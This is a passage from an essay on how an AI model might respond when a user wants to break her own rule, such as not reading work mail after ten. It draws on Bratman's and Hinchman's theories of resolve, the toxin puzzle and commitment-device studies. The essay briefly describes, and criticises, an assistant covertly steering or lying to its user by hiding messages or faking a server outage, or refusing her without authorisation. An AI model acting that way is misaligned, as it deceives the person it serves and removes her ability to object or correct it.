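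An invented example shows how much a good sign can establish. Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests to override a policy, of which 20 are revisions and 80 are lapses, leaving aside justified exceptions like the night of the hospital news. In 70 per cent of the revisions and 10 per cent of the lapses, the person asks, unprompted, for the change to apply from tomorrow as well.

| | Revisions | Lapses | Total |
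|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the change to hold from tomorrow | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Doesn't ask for this | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 22 requests with the sign, 14 are revisions, or about 64 per cent. That is much higher than the 20 per cent the assistant started with, but an assistant that rewrote the policy every time it saw the sign would be wrong in more than a third of these cases. It also cannot treat all of the other 78 requests as lapses, because 6 of them, about 8 per cent, are revisions.

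The result also depends heavily on how often people revise their policies. If only 5 requests in 100 were revisions, the same sign would appear on average in 3.5 revisions and 9.5 lapses, so only 27 per cent of the requests showing it would be revisions. An assistant that has just met someone doesn't know how often that person revises their policies.

Two signs together can be stronger evidence than one. Suppose that 60 per cent of revisions and 15 per cent of lapses reach the assistant when the person is well away from the temptation, whether or not the person mentions tomorrow. Of the 22 requests that mention tomorrow, 8.4 revisions and 1.2 lapses would then have both signs, so 87.5 per cent of the requests with both would be revisions. The real gain would probably be smaller because the signs overlap, since people who plan ahead tend both to ask in the morning and to think about next week.

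The assistant should therefore ask when the signs leave real doubt. In the earlier example of the nurse's Thursday shift, asking was worth the annoyance if the chance that she was acting against her policy was above 15 per cent. With one sign, the chance of a lapse is 36 per cent, so the assistant should ask. With both, it is 12.5 per cent, so the assistant could reasonably make the change and tell her it has done so.

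The assistant's wording matters because Holton's resolute person succeeds by not reopening the question. Asking Ruth "Do you still want your ten o'clock rule?" invites her to deliberate at the worst moment. HabitLab users who were asked repeatedly when they opened Facebook mostly ended up choosing no intervention. The assistant can instead ask "Has something come up tonight?", which Ruth can answer with a fact. If she says that her colleague is in hospital, the matter is clear. If nothing has come up, answering the question helps her notice that.

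The assistant should also avoid supplying the sign. Once it offers a button marked "from tomorrow too", or Ruth learns that those words open the inbox, people will use them during lapses. If the share of lapses with the sign rose from 10 to 40 per cent, there would be 32 lapses with the sign and still only 14 revisions, so only 30 per cent of requests with the sign would be real revisions. It is better to handle today's request separately from the change to the rule. The assistant can wait until tomorrow to confirm a change meant to start then, and a person who has really revised the rule loses little by the delay.

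### A fair way to change a policy

An assistant that keeps someone's policies also controls how easily they can change them, and it could hold them to their past decisions by making revision tedious. People should be able to start a revision at any time, in ordinary words, without finding a settings page or defending themselves. Ruth should be able to say at midnight that she wants to rethink the rule, and have the assistant raise it with her at breakfast.

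People can tighten a rule as hastily as they loosen one. After a bad night, Ruth might tell the assistant to block all work mail at home for ever. Remorse distorts judgement too, so the assistant should give her the same chance to confirm a tighter rule as a looser one.

The revision must also be the person's own. If the assistant drafts a new policy and the nurse merely accepts it, the policy may not be hers. The assistant can remind her of facts she may have forgotten, such as how often she has made the same exception, but she should say what the new policy is.

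The assistant should record and date the nurse's revision and keep the version it replaces. It should also record the level of the change, so that it doesn't treat a new rule about Thursdays as a reason to give her daughter less weight. After a few months, the nurse can look back and see whether she revised a policy once for a good reason or loosened it a little every time money was short.

Finally, the prompt to revise a policy should not come from anyone who benefits from the answer. A company that earns more when people spend longer in their inboxes has an interest in asking Ruth, often and late, whether her rule still suits her. A hospital that gave its nurses an assistant would have an interest in suggesting that evenings matter less. Even a neutral developer may prefer policies that are simpler to apply. When the assistant raises a policy for review, it should tell the person what prompted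 the question.

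## Temptation and the authority of an earlier resolve

Ruth's assistant has to work out whether she has changed her mind, but Ruth can face a harder question herself. Suppose she knows at midnight that she hasn't given up her rule, but also sincerely thinks, just then, that reading her mail would be better. If she wants the decision to be her own, it isn't clear whether she should follow the rule or her judgment at that moment.

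Bratman studies this question through the case of a woman who knows in the morning that she will be tempted to drink heavily at a party that night. She thinks this would be a bad idea in light of what matters to her. She also knows that her judgment will shift at the party in favour of drinking more, and that if she drank more, her judgment would later shift back and she would regret it. So she resolves to have only one glass.

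If she keeps the resolve, she acts against what she thinks best at the party, so she seems not to govern herself at that moment. If she drops it, she breaks the connection between her plan and her later action, and Bratman thinks that governing oneself over time requires such connections. Neither course looks like self-governance, yet most people would consider stopping at one glass a prime example of it. Binding herself beforehand, as Ulysses did, would keep her sober but wouldn't remove the difficulty, because self-governance over time requires self-governance at each step.

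### How the evaluation flips

The shift can happen without any new information. Suppose the drinker makes her resolve on Monday, the party is on Saturday, and she has a piano exam two days after the party. A heavy night is worth 50 to her, playing well in the exam is worth 100, and she can't have both. She divides each amount by one plus the delay in days, the formula for temptation that Evans and colleagues used.

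| Days before the party | Heavy night | Playing well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50/6 = 8.3 | 100/8 = 12.5 |
| 2 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/5 = 20 |
| 1 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/4 = 25 |
| 0 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/3 = 33.3 |

The order flips one day before the party, when both options are worth 25. Impatience alone wouldn't cause this. If each day of delay cut a reward's value by a fifth, the exam would be worth 64 for every 50 the party was worth, whether she compared them on Monday or in the doorway on Saturday. The order flips because, under the first formula, a reward's value climbs steeply just before it arrives.

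These numbers describe what attracts the drinker. In Bratman's case her judgement shifts too, and at the party she thinks drinking more really is better. Unlike someone who reaches for a second glass while thinking she shouldn't, she has no present judgement that supports her resolve.

The fact that the same woman made the resolve does little to explain its authority. Hinchman (2014), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, argues that it makes the matter more puzzling. If she lets the morning's decision override her view at the party, she seems to treat the woman at the party as somebody else, whose view doesn't count as hers. Someone on a diet may expect to find her resolve unfortunate, even unfair, when the desserts arrive, but she also expects it to go on seeming reasonable to her, not simply to restrain her. A defence of willpower has to explain how the resolve can still seem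 reasonable at that point.

### Simpler answers

One answer is that the present evaluation always takes priority. Brian Hedden defends a theory of this general kind, which he calls time-slice-centric in *Replies to Döring and Eker, Snedegar and Lenman* (2017). On such a theory, all requirements of rationality are synchronic, which *Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines as concerning how things ought to be at a particular time. The resolve can still matter at the party, but only through attitudes the drinker has there, such as a dislike of breaking her word to herself. If she has no such attitudes, it isn't irrational for her to drink.

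This view avoids holding anyone to a plan merely because they once made it. A defender can also say that the drinker is unlucky or imprudent and should have stayed at home. But on this view, someone who stops at one glass governs herself no better than someone who doesn't, unless a present attitude explains the difference.

A second possibility is that she reasons her way back to her earlier judgement. At the party she knows that her evaluation differs from the ones she had in the morning and will have tomorrow, so she might adjust it towards them. Suppose she rates stopping at one glass, compared with drinking heavily, at +3 in the morning, −2 at the party and +3 the next day. The average is about +1.3, which favours stopping.

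Bratman raises several objections to this kind of smoothing. At the party she thinks her other evaluations are mistaken, so she needs a good reason to move towards them, and a wish for tidy opinions isn't one. Her resolve also makes no difference to the result, since another guest with the same three evaluations who had resolved nothing would get the same +1.3. Finally, smoothing can't help Sartre's young man, whose evaluation of his two options never changes.

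The objection about mistaken evaluations seems too quick. If the drinker has learned at previous parties that she judges poorly at them, she has evidence against tonight's judgement, just as Ruth does at midnight. The point about the resolve is stronger. That evidence would be equally good for a guest who had made no resolve, so it could show that drinking more is a bad idea without showing that the resolve has any authority.

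The drinker might also bet a friend a large sum that she will stop at one glass, which would give her a new reason to stop. Bratman treats this as a case of the "snowball effect", in which acting on a plan creates further reasons to carry it out, as when a traveller buys a nonrefundable ticket. The bet can work well, but her present evaluation then favors stopping, so she no longer needs the resolve to override it.

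Holton answers that she should not reopen the question. Bratman agrees that this is often sensible. But people sometimes reconsider and still hold firm, with no bet to protect them, and Bratman wants to explain how they can be governing themselves when they do. Hinchman also thinks Holton expects too little of an intention, because his approach treats a resolve only as a way to get something one wants.

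### Expected regret and the toxin puzzle

Bratman's first answer appeals to what the person will think later. He proposed it in 1999 in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, partly in response to two theories of planning. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman found one theory, resolution, too restrictive because it doesn't let people change their choices when their ranking of the options changes. The other, sophistication, couldn't explain why people should sometimes keep an intention even when they currently rank another option higher.

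His alternative is the no-regret condition, under which the person expects that she won't regret following through on her intention and that she will regret not following through. The drinker meets this condition because she expects to be glad tomorrow if she stops at one glass and sorry if she doesn't. Bratman calls the later point from which she looks back "plan's end", and her attitude to what she did will not change after it.

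A puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983 shows why the condition needs regret and not just persistence. A billionaire with a reliable device for detecting intentions will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account hours before noon, and you don't have to drink the toxin to get it. The offer rules out tricks, such as a side bet or a machine that administers the toxin.

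At noon you will already have the money or not, so drinking can only make you ill. You know this at midnight, so it seems you can't form the intention to drink, however much you want the money.

| | The drinker's resolve | The toxin intention |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of forming it | None unless she keeps it | A million dollars |
| Benefit of carrying it out | Playing well in the exam | None, and a day or two of illness |
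| Expects to regret carrying it out | No | Yes |
| Expects to regret dropping it | Yes | No |

Now suppose the billionaire pays you for drinking the toxin. You could easily form the intention to drink it, and if your nerve failed when you saw the glass, you could remind yourself that you wouldn't regret drinking it. This is now a case of ordinary temptation. The original puzzle is therefore a good test for any defence of willpower. An argument that sticking to a plan is valuable in itself would justify the drinker's restraint, but it would also justify drinking the toxin in the original puzzle, where you gain nothing by drinking it.

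The no-regret condition passes this test, but it doesn't explain why the drinker's view the next day should settle what she does at the party. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (Hinchman 2010) notes that Bratman originally supported the condition by pointing out that planners need stable intentions. The drinker could accept that and still ask why she should be stable tonight. Bratman needed to show that keeping the resolve is connected to her standpoint while she is holding the glass.

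### Letting the resolve speak for her

Bratman's *Temptation Revisited* (reprinted in 2007) explores the idea that a person's earlier commitment, rather than her present evaluation, can sometimes represent her standpoint when she is tempted. If the drinker's resolve is part of her standpoint at the party, she does not act against herself by stopping at one glass.

This works best for someone with a standing policy, like the man who has only one glass of wine with dinner. But a person may have resolved this morning about this evening only. If we have only that resolve and her present evaluation to go on, it is hard to say why the resolve should win, since a person's evaluation normally has a strong claim to show where she stands. Bratman later concluded that his arguments in the essay weren't general enough.

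Bratman has also moved away from relying on general patterns. In *Planning, time, and self-governance* (2021), a set of replies to critics, he tells Chrisoula Andreou that a person's assessment in favour of a general pattern of action is common and important but need not play a fundamental role in willpower. Ruth's ten o'clock rule and the drinker's single evening should therefore have the same basic explanation.

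### An end of governing oneself over time

In his 2018 account, Bratman adds something to the drinker's standpoint that can favour the resolve. This is an end, roughly something a person cares about for its own sake. Ends differ from intentions because people often have ends they know they can't achieve together.

In earlier proposals, Jordan Howard Sobel suggested that the person values steadfastness, and Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested that the plan she chose influences her preferences. Bratman worries that either would amount to a taste for keeping one's mind tidy. Thomas Kelly, discussing sunk costs, suggests that people may care about preventing their earlier efforts from having been in vain. That can be sensible, but the drinker may have done nothing about her resolve since breakfast except make it, in which case she has no earlier efforts to save from being in vain.

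Bratman's candidate is the goal of governing oneself over time. He thinks that people constantly face temptation, including the temptation to procrastinate, and that the best explanation of how planners can resist it while still governing themselves is that they care, perhaps only implicitly, about governing themselves over time. This goal is also more plausibly worth caring about than tidiness is.

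The end is conditional. It applies only when the person is engaged in a planned activity and her standpoint at the time would support a choice that also keeps her plans connected. If it were simply a wish for as much self-governance as possible, it would count against taking a nap. The end is also reflexive, because the standpoint that must support the choice includes the end itself.

Bratman's account doesn't use numbers, but the invented ones can illustrate it. At the party, a heavy night is worth 50 to the drinker and playing well is worth 33.3. Suppose that governing herself over time is worth 20 to her. Stopping at one glass is then worth 53.3, so her standpoint, with this end included, supports stopping, and the end applies. If the end were worth only 10, stopping would be worth 43.3, the condition would fail, and the end would not apply. The end has to be worth more than 16.7 for the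 condition to hold.

People reason in this way without difficulty, although it may look circular, because the end counts in favour of stopping only if stopping would be the better choice with the end counted. For example, a man who dislikes opera may go with a friend because her company would make the evening worthwhile, even though he will have her company only if he goes.

Once the drinker's standpoint favours stopping, her evaluation can shift back too, since it concerns what is best in light of what matters to her. She can now think that stopping is better, partly because she would be governing herself, so stopping no longer requires her to act against her evaluation. Bratman has the end affect her standpoint before her evaluation because he thinks that a person's standpoint determines what matters to her.

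The same end gives Sartre's young man some reason not to shuffle between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. His standpoint already allows him to stay with his mother, so the end can favour his choice to do so. But it may not make that choice clearly better, because he may still be unable to compare the two options.

Millgram, reviewing *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the 2018 collection containing Bratman's account, points out that the aim of governing oneself over time gives a person a reason at each moment. This answers the complaint that a drinker who keeps her earlier resolve is worshipping her plan. It also brings Bratman closer to the view that only the present matters, since the resolve gets its authority from something she cares about at the party. A theorist like Hedden could accept that much. The remaining disagreement is whether rationality requires people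 to care about governing themselves over time, or some merely happen to.

### Why the end doesn't favour the toxin

The new end seems to bring back the toxin problem. Suppose you somehow formed the intention at midnight and received the money. If keeping your plans connected by drinking at noon is worth 20 to you, and avoiding the illness is worth only 15, it seems you should drink. Bratman doesn't want to answer merely that people care more about avoiding illness than about this end, because he has allowed that the end can outweigh the drinker's wish for more wine.

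He therefore makes later regret part of the account of self-governance itself. A plan covers a period of time, which usually includes looking back on how one carried it out. Over that whole period, the drinker who stops at one glass acts together with her self of that morning and her self of the next day. If you drink the toxin, you act together with your self at midnight but not with your later self, who will regret it. Drinking it is therefore not a way of governing yourself over time, so the end of governing yourself over time can't support drinking it, however much weight that end has.

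Regret here depends on what the person believed when she acted. If the drinker goes home after one glass and her taxi crashes, she may wish she had stayed, but this isn't regret about her decision given the information she had.

The weak point is deciding when a plan ends. A resolve to have one glass tonight could end at midnight, at breakfast, after the exam on Monday, or at no definite time. Bratman says that plans implicitly include the relevant later reflections, which is plausible for the drinker because she made her resolve with the next day in mind. Policies are less clear, since Ruth's rule has no end date. The natural solution is to ask how she will see each application of the rule once the night is over. She can judge from many earlier mornings, while someone who made a rule yesterday has to guess.

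### Regret for the wrong reason

Hinchman accepts that regret matters but thinks Bratman describes the wrong kind. His first counterexample changes the toxin case so that you would lose something by reconsidering. You have an important lecture to give in the afternoon, and a serious objection to your argument has just occurred to you. If you spend the morning reconsidering whether to drink, you will lose the time you need to prepare, which matters more to you than avoiding the illness. The toxin won't make you ill until that night.

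Both parts of the no-regret condition now seem to hold. If you drink without reconsidering, you won't regret it, because you will have saved your lecture. If you reconsider and don't drink, you will regret having spent the time. But Hinchman argues that you still can't form the intention at midnight, because you have a reason not to reconsider but no reason to drink. You would be equally free of regret after doing almost anything that kept your mind on the lecture. He earlier thought the intention was possible in this case and changed his mind, so his conclusion is open to dispute.

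Bratman's 2018 account is better equipped than the original condition to handle this example, because it also requires that the person's standpoint support the act. Yours would presumably support leaving the glass alone if you could do so without stopping to think. But the example shows that expected regret can be about the trouble of changing course rather than whether the course was right. An assistant could easily produce this kind of regret. If Ruth had to go through twenty minutes of menus to open her inbox, she would often regret the attempt, and her rule would seem to pass the test however foolish it was.

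In Hinchman's second counterexample, you are about to join a cult that will reprogram you to hate your parents. You still love them, so you plan to spend a week showing them that, in the hope that they will later understand that the change wasn't their fault. You expect to regret that week soon afterward, and to go on regretting it. On Bratman's condition, this plan should be as impossible to form as the intention to drink the toxin. Yet you can clearly form it, and if you were tempted to skip the visit to make life simpler, you would have good reason to resist.

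Bratman might reply that the plan ends when the week does, before the cult changes you. But you are acting partly for how your parents will see things afterwards, so the plan's purpose extends past the change. Asking what you believed about the facts doesn't help either, because the cult has changed your values and may not have affected your memory of the facts.

Less strange cases have the same structure. Someone may expect to become more conservative with age, or expect that having children will change her view that suburbs are for sell-outs. These expectations needn't determine what she can sensibly plan now. Hinchman also mentions a person who expects to end up depressed and destitute, as his parents did, and to find all his efforts pointless. Expecting to regret his efforts is a poor reason to abandon them.

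Hinchman's solution is to treat the view from the plan's end as part of the plan, not as a prediction of how you will actually feel. He replaces ordinary regret with "trust-regret", which is regret at having relied on your earlier self, as when you ask "What on earth was I thinking?" You can regret the result of an action without regretting that reliance, as when a sensible plan has bad consequences nobody could have foreseen. Only fair regret counts, so the cult's hostility to your parents doesn't undermine your week with them.

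This handles the examples well, but it depends heavily on what "fair" means. The idea becomes more definite if we ask whose standpoint the regret comes from. The drinker will look back with the concerns she had when she made the resolve, so her regret shows that she departed from them that evening, whereas the cult member will look back with concerns that someone else gave him. Regret therefore seems to support a resolve when the person returns to the standpoint from which she made it, and much less clearly when she has acquired a new one. New concerns can be wiser than old ones, so she may have reason to change her plans, but that reason comes from what she has learned, not from the prospect of regret.

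### Whether everyone has this end

An account that depends on the end of self-governance applies only to people who have that end, and Millgram doubts that most people do. He points to readers of romance novels and thrillers, who enjoy imagining that passion or events have swept them away. People have children, take jobs that put them at the mercy of an employer, and use their phones to rearrange their plans by the minute. An outsider inferring their ends from this behaviour would rank self-governance well below convenience.

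He also mentions a battalion commander who lets others set his goals. If the commander's planning is incoherent, he seems to make the same mistake a self-governing person would, so the explanation of that mistake shouldn't depend on how much he cares about governing himself.

Some of this evidence is weak. A person can enjoy a thriller without wanting to be kidnapped, and someone who chooses to have children may be carrying out the most important plan of her life. The end of self-governance is also conditional, so a person can have it without wanting every hour to follow a plan. But Millgram is right that its strength must vary. In the invented example, the drinker stops at one glass only if self-governance is worth at least 16.7 to her, and it may not be.

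In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman argues that having self-governance as an end is rationally self-sustaining. A person who has this end governs herself partly by means of it, so when she reflects on whether to keep it, she has support for doing so. This may reassure people who already have the end, but it is less clear what it offers someone who doesn't care about self-governance.

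Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, grants that self-governance can explain why a person's plans should be coherent at a given time, but questions whether any notion of self-governance over time can support norms about sticking to plans. Coherence at a time and stability over time do seem different. Someone who intends to spend Saturday both in Paris and in Rome may have no clear position on what to do. If she decides on Monday to spend it in Paris and on Tuesday switches to Rome, she has a clear position throughout, even though it changes.

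This difference matters for Bratman because he also has to avoid bootstrapping, in which a person creates a reason for doing something simply by deciding to do it. He replies that his appeal to self-governance over time supports the basic norms of planning and need not lead to unacceptable bootstrapping. His 2018 account offers some protection. Deciding to drink the toxin creates no reason to drink it, because one would later regret drinking it. Nor does a gloomy resolve to leave one's own birthday party at nine create a reason to leave, if one expects to be glad the next day of having stayed.

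Some bootstrapping remains, though. Imagine two guests with the same evaluations and the same exam, only one of whom resolved on Monday to stop at one glass. She has a reason to stop that the other lacks, because she decided to. This seems acceptable, since the decision adds support to something she already had reason to do and will be glad to have done. It is harder to accept that everyone is required to keep such a resolve. The more modest claim that keeping it can be a way of governing oneself is enough to solve the puzzle about the drinker, even if Tenenbaum is right that there is no general norm behind it.

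Other critics go further. In *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, a 2025 conference abstract, Shemmer argues that self-governance can't give people a reason, on every particular occasion, to keep their plans coherent, even at a single time. He thinks they have general reasons to do so, which are enough to make plans central to how people deliberate. Tenenbaum's wider view, in *Minimalism about Intention*, is that theories of practical rationality should give intentions a far more modest role and return the main role to actions.

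### When a policy outranks a present want

On an ordinary night, Ruth has good reason to follow her rule. She made it to deal with the desire she now has, and she still cares about what it protects. She has regretted enough late nights with her inbox to know that she would regret another at breakfast, when she would have the same concerns that led her to make the rule. If she also cares about running her own evenings, she can keep the rule at midnight without betraying herself, even though her view of what is best has temporarily changed.

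The policy loses this priority when she cares more about something else. Bratman allows that other ends can outweigh the end of governing oneself over time. Someone may decisively reject an earlier plan and still govern herself at that moment, though she gives up some self-governance over time. A planner who could never do this would be rigid. Bratman quotes Sartre's remark that an old project can collapse in the light of a new one "which rises on its ruins".

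A policy can also resemble the toxin intention. Suppose Ruth's employer pays fifty pounds to anyone who registers a rule against evening email, whether or not they follow the rule. Ruth registers one for the money. Her rule looks the same on record as a sincere one, but her reason for making it was satisfied once she was paid. If she wants to read her mail at midnight, and expects neither to sleep badly nor to regret it, the rule does not take priority over what she wants.

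A momentary want is not always a temptation. For thirty years Daniel's policy has been to ignore his own tiredness. One evening a neighbour asks him to help move a wardrobe, and he wants to say no and go to bed. If he expects to wake up glad that he rested, breaking the policy would not be giving in to temptation, and even on Bratman's view he has no reason of this kind to keep it. But he may instead expect to wake up guilty, hearing his father's voice. Bratman's condition, read simply as a prediction of regret, would then favour moving the wardrobe. On Hinchman's version, Daniel can ask whether the guilt would be fair, and if he thinks his tiredness matters as much as anyone else's, he can go to bed.

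## What an assistant may do when someone wants to break their own rule

Ulysses wanted to hear the sirens and survive, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. The plan works, but Bratman calls it self-management rather than self-governance, because self-governance requires Ulysses to govern himself at each step, and the ropes prevent that while the sirens sing.

An assistant that locks Ruth out of her inbox at midnight does much the same for her. She sleeps, as she planned to. But if she now thinks reading her mail would be better, and nothing she cares about tonight leads her back to the rule, then she keeps to her plan because of the lock and not by her own choice.

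Ropes can still be a good idea, since Ulysses would have died without them. They may even help someone govern himself later. Agnes Callard and Jennifer Morton presented Bratman with cases in which a failure of self-governance at one moment leads to changes that support it afterwards. He replies that self-governance over time begins after the failure, though he is willing "by courtesy" to say it began at the earlier moment. A month of locked inboxes might leave Ruth rested enough to keep her rule unaided the next month.

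An assistant is more like Ulysses's crew than the rope that tied him to the mast. Homer's sailors had wax in their ears and orders to tie him tighter if he struggled. Ruth's assistant can hear what she says and ask her about it, so it has more options than the sailors had and more responsibility for what it does.

### Six responses

The table ranks the assistant's possible responses by how much each takes the decision away from Ruth, and the response she can't see comes last.

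| Response | What happens at midnight | Authority it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | The inbox opens | Her request | Her rule never has any effect |
| Remind | The assistant mentions her rule and her reason for it, and opens the inbox if she still wants it | A rule she has given the assistant | She stops reading the reminders |
| Ask for a reason | The assistant asks whether something has come up, and accepts her answer | The same, and preferably her agreement to be asked | She learns which answers work |
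| Delay | The inbox opens after a wait | Her agreement to the wait and its length | She sits up, or the matter was urgent |
| Refuse | The inbox stays shut until morning | An explicit and limited instruction to refuse her | The rule is out of date, or didn't foresee tonight |
| Steer covertly | The assistant hides messages or pretends the server is down | Nothing she hasn't been told about can authorise it | She can't object to it or correct it |

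Complying leaves the decision with Ruth. If she has revised her rule or has good grounds for an exception, complying is all that respecting her requires. If she is having a lapse, the assistant hasn't caused it, but it hasn't been neutral either. Someone who agrees to look after a friend's cigarettes and hands them over at the first request has broken that agreement.

Reminding someone of her rule and her reason for it, then letting her decide, fits well with the view that a resolve gets its authority from what she still cares about when she is tempted. The assistant needs little authority to do this if she has told it about the rule, but more if it has only inferred one, because she may not want to hear its conclusions.

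Asking Ruth for a reason becomes a problem if the assistant judges whether her answer is good enough. She would then have to persuade it, and articulate users would get their mail more easily than inarticulate ones with the same need. The question helps her mainly because she has to answer it, so the assistant can accept whatever reason she gives.

Under the discounting formula that made the drinker's preferences flip at the party, a delay can weaken the temptation itself. Suppose reading the mail is worth 10 to Ruth, a good night's sleep is worth 60 to her at eight in the morning, and she divides each by one plus the delay in hours. At midnight the mail is worth 10 and the sleep 60/9 = 6.7, so she wants the mail. If the assistant won't open the inbox until a quarter to one, the mail is worth only 10/1.75 = 5.7 at midnight, and she would rather go to bed. But if she stays up until a quarter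 to one, the mail is available at once and worth 10 again, against 60/8.25 = 7.3 for the sleep, so the wait helps only if she uses it to go to bed. She should also know that the assistant is making her wait, because an inbox that merely seems slow to load is a covert refusal.

Refusing requires much more. Ruth must have told the assistant to turn down her own later requests, and must have understood which requests she meant. The instruction should expire unless she renews it, and she should be able to cancel it whenever she is calm. She also needs a way to override it that same night. The assistant can then reasonably hold out against simple insistence until morning, because that is what she asked it to resist. This is defensible partly because little is at stake, since one evening's mail can wait and she can probably still open it on her laptop. That justification would not apply if the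 assistant controlled her only way of getting home.

Covert steering comes last, even though it may restrict Ruth less than refusal does, since moving a few messages down a list leaves them all within reach. She can argue with a refusal or change the instruction behind it, but she can't do either about steering she hasn't noticed. If the assistant secretly moves the tempting messages down the list for a month, she may also wrongly conclude that she has learned to leave them alone.

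Ruth might give the assistant permission in advance to lie to her if it has to, just as people ask friends to hide things from them. But if she knows that it may lie about her mail after ten, she can't believe it when it tells her that nobody needs her, which is the one report that would let her sleep.

### What happened to people who bound themselves

Economists have tested commitment devices, arrangements by which people remove some of their later options or make them more expensive. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a Philippine bank to offer 710 of its existing or former clients, chosen at random from 1,777, an account that restricted access to their savings. Of the 710, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened one. The offer raised savings by 81 per cent on average, according to John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, but half of those who opened the account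 paid in nothing after the opening balance. Of the 62 who locked their money until they reached a target amount, six reached it within a year.

John ran her own trial with 913 people in low-income areas of Mindanao, in the southern Philippines. Everyone received a free savings account and a personal plan for saving towards an expense such as school fees or house repairs. She then offered half of them, chosen at random, an account that made the plan binding. They would deposit a fixed amount every week or fortnight, and if they defaulted, they would pay a penalty to charity, in an amount they set themselves.

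Twenty-seven per cent of people accepted the offer. By the dates people had set for their goals, about 130 days later on average, bank savings were 429 pesos higher among everyone offered the account than in the control group, or about three days' wages. If the offer changed nothing for those who declined, it added about 429/0.27 ≈ 1,600 pesos for each person who accepted. Yet 55 per cent of those who accepted defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, around a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account opened, so few of these people had any extra savings to offset the penalty.

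Bad luck doesn't explain this pattern well. Illness or lost work would have stopped people at all stages of their plans, but most either stopped paying at once or finished. John thinks many had chosen penalties too small to overcome the temptation to spend. Her measures of self-knowledge support this explanation, since the contract attracted people who knew they had a problem but underestimated it. For a given degree of impatience, people who were more aware of it were less likely to sign, and those of them who did sign set higher penalties and defaulted less.

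John also compared her results with earlier studies. The table shows some of those studies, with the share of people who accepted the commitment and the share of those who accepted who kept it.

| Commitment | Accepted | Kept to it | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed savings deposits with a self-chosen penalty (John's trial) | 27% | 45% finished the plan | 150–300 pesos |
| Savings locked until a goal (John's trial) | 42% | 21% paid in again after opening | Savings frozen |
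| Savings forfeited after a failed nicotine test | 11% | 34% passed at six months | The savings |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% | $58 staked on average |
| Bet on one's own weight loss | Study covered only people who had bet | 20% won | $143 on average |
| Payment only for passing an alcohol test | 32–49% | 63% passed | 30–60 rupees a day |

In the smoking trial, people offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to quit smoking, so it helped some of them. But those who signed and failed the test lost an average of 277 pesos. John warns against treating every failure as a harm, since someone who misses a target may still have gained from trying. That is a fair point about a smoker who cut down for five months, but it hardly applies to a saver who stopped on the first day and lost a day's wage.

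The savers, smokers and dieters were all pursuing their own goals, although a marketer had helped John's savers draw up their plan. Their failures are therefore relevant to Ruth, who also chose her rule. If her assistant refuses to open the inbox, she faces no penalty for failing, and she can't break her rule through the assistant. The harm to her is more like that to people whose savings stayed frozen in accounts they had abandoned. She could put up with the inconvenience of the lock every night and still read the same mail on her laptop.

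So someone's request to be refused is poor evidence that refusal will help them. The assistant could start with a two-week trial and check after the first few nights, by which point most of John's defaulters had already dropped out. If Ruth is getting round the lock, a stricter one might help, but she may have chosen the wrong rule.

### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

The closest legal practice is in mental health care. Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that their manic episodes start with a few days when they feel wonderful, see no need for treatment, spend their savings and stop answering their family. While well, they can write a self-binding directive, often called a Ulysses contract, which asks doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time.

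Dutch mental health law explicitly provides for self-binding directives. The patient writes the directive with a care provider, and it must describe the circumstances in which it takes effect and the care the patient wants then. A clinician who is not treating the patient confirms that the patient was able to judge their own interests when signing. When the episode comes, a judge must still authorise the compulsory care. Washington State instead lets people decide, when they write a directive, whether they will be able to revoke it while they lack capacity.

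Describing the circumstances in advance stops a doctor from reading the directive as general permission, and the outside clinician makes it harder for a relative or a hospital to dictate what it says. The judge hears from the patient as they are now, which none of the other safeguards guarantees.

An assistant has no such safeguards. Nobody examines Ruth's state of mind when she types her rule, and no third person hears her when she wants to break it at midnight. More importantly, she still has the capacity to decide, which Margo had lost. The hard psychiatric case is the start of an episode, when the patient can still pass a test of capacity but already thinks in ways they warned about. Ruth at midnight slightly resembles that patient. But she risks a bad night, which doesn't justify as much force as the ruin the patient risks. A directive can support an assistant's refusal only in the limited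 form already described, with a short term and an exit.

### Tests of assistants that hold people to a goal

No published experiment has yet tried all six responses. The assistant that Choi and colleagues built is a good test of reminding, because it never blocks anything. It asks polite questions, such as whether the user would like to restart what they had planned, every 30 seconds until the user returns, and then praises the user.

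Each of the 22 participants spent a week with this assistant, a week with a simple program that repeated their stated intention every 25 minutes, and a week with one that only recorded their activity, in random order. With the assistant, people rated their sessions as closer to what they had intended than with the simple reminder (4.44 against 4.23 out of five) and felt more absorbed in their work (3.74 against 3.34, and 2.90 with recording alone). They also found it more disruptive, and they didn't rate it as significantly more supportive than the simple reminder. Of the 161 notifications that users judged, they marked 50 as mistaken.

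The fall in off-task time is a little less impressive because the estimate came from the same kind of model judgement that triggered the notifications. The users' own ratings are more independent, and there the advantage over a plain reminder was small. In a result that bears directly on Ruth, a participant who often stayed up late at the computer said that wasting less time there had let them go to bed earlier.

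Participants in this study entered 1,248 different intentions of their own. The assistant had no fixed list of worthwhile activities, so if someone intended to rest with a video, opening their work messages would count as the distraction. But people set these intentions at the start of sessions that lasted 46 minutes on average, so the study shows that reminders help people carry out what they decided in the past hour. It doesn't test reminders about a rule that someone made last month and now wants to break.

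Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, come closer to that conflict with GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which a person's immediate preference works against their long-term goal. For example, someone wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts. Each scenario gives the assistant facts the person doesn't know and describes what the assistant would gain by agreeing, such as better reviews and users who stay.

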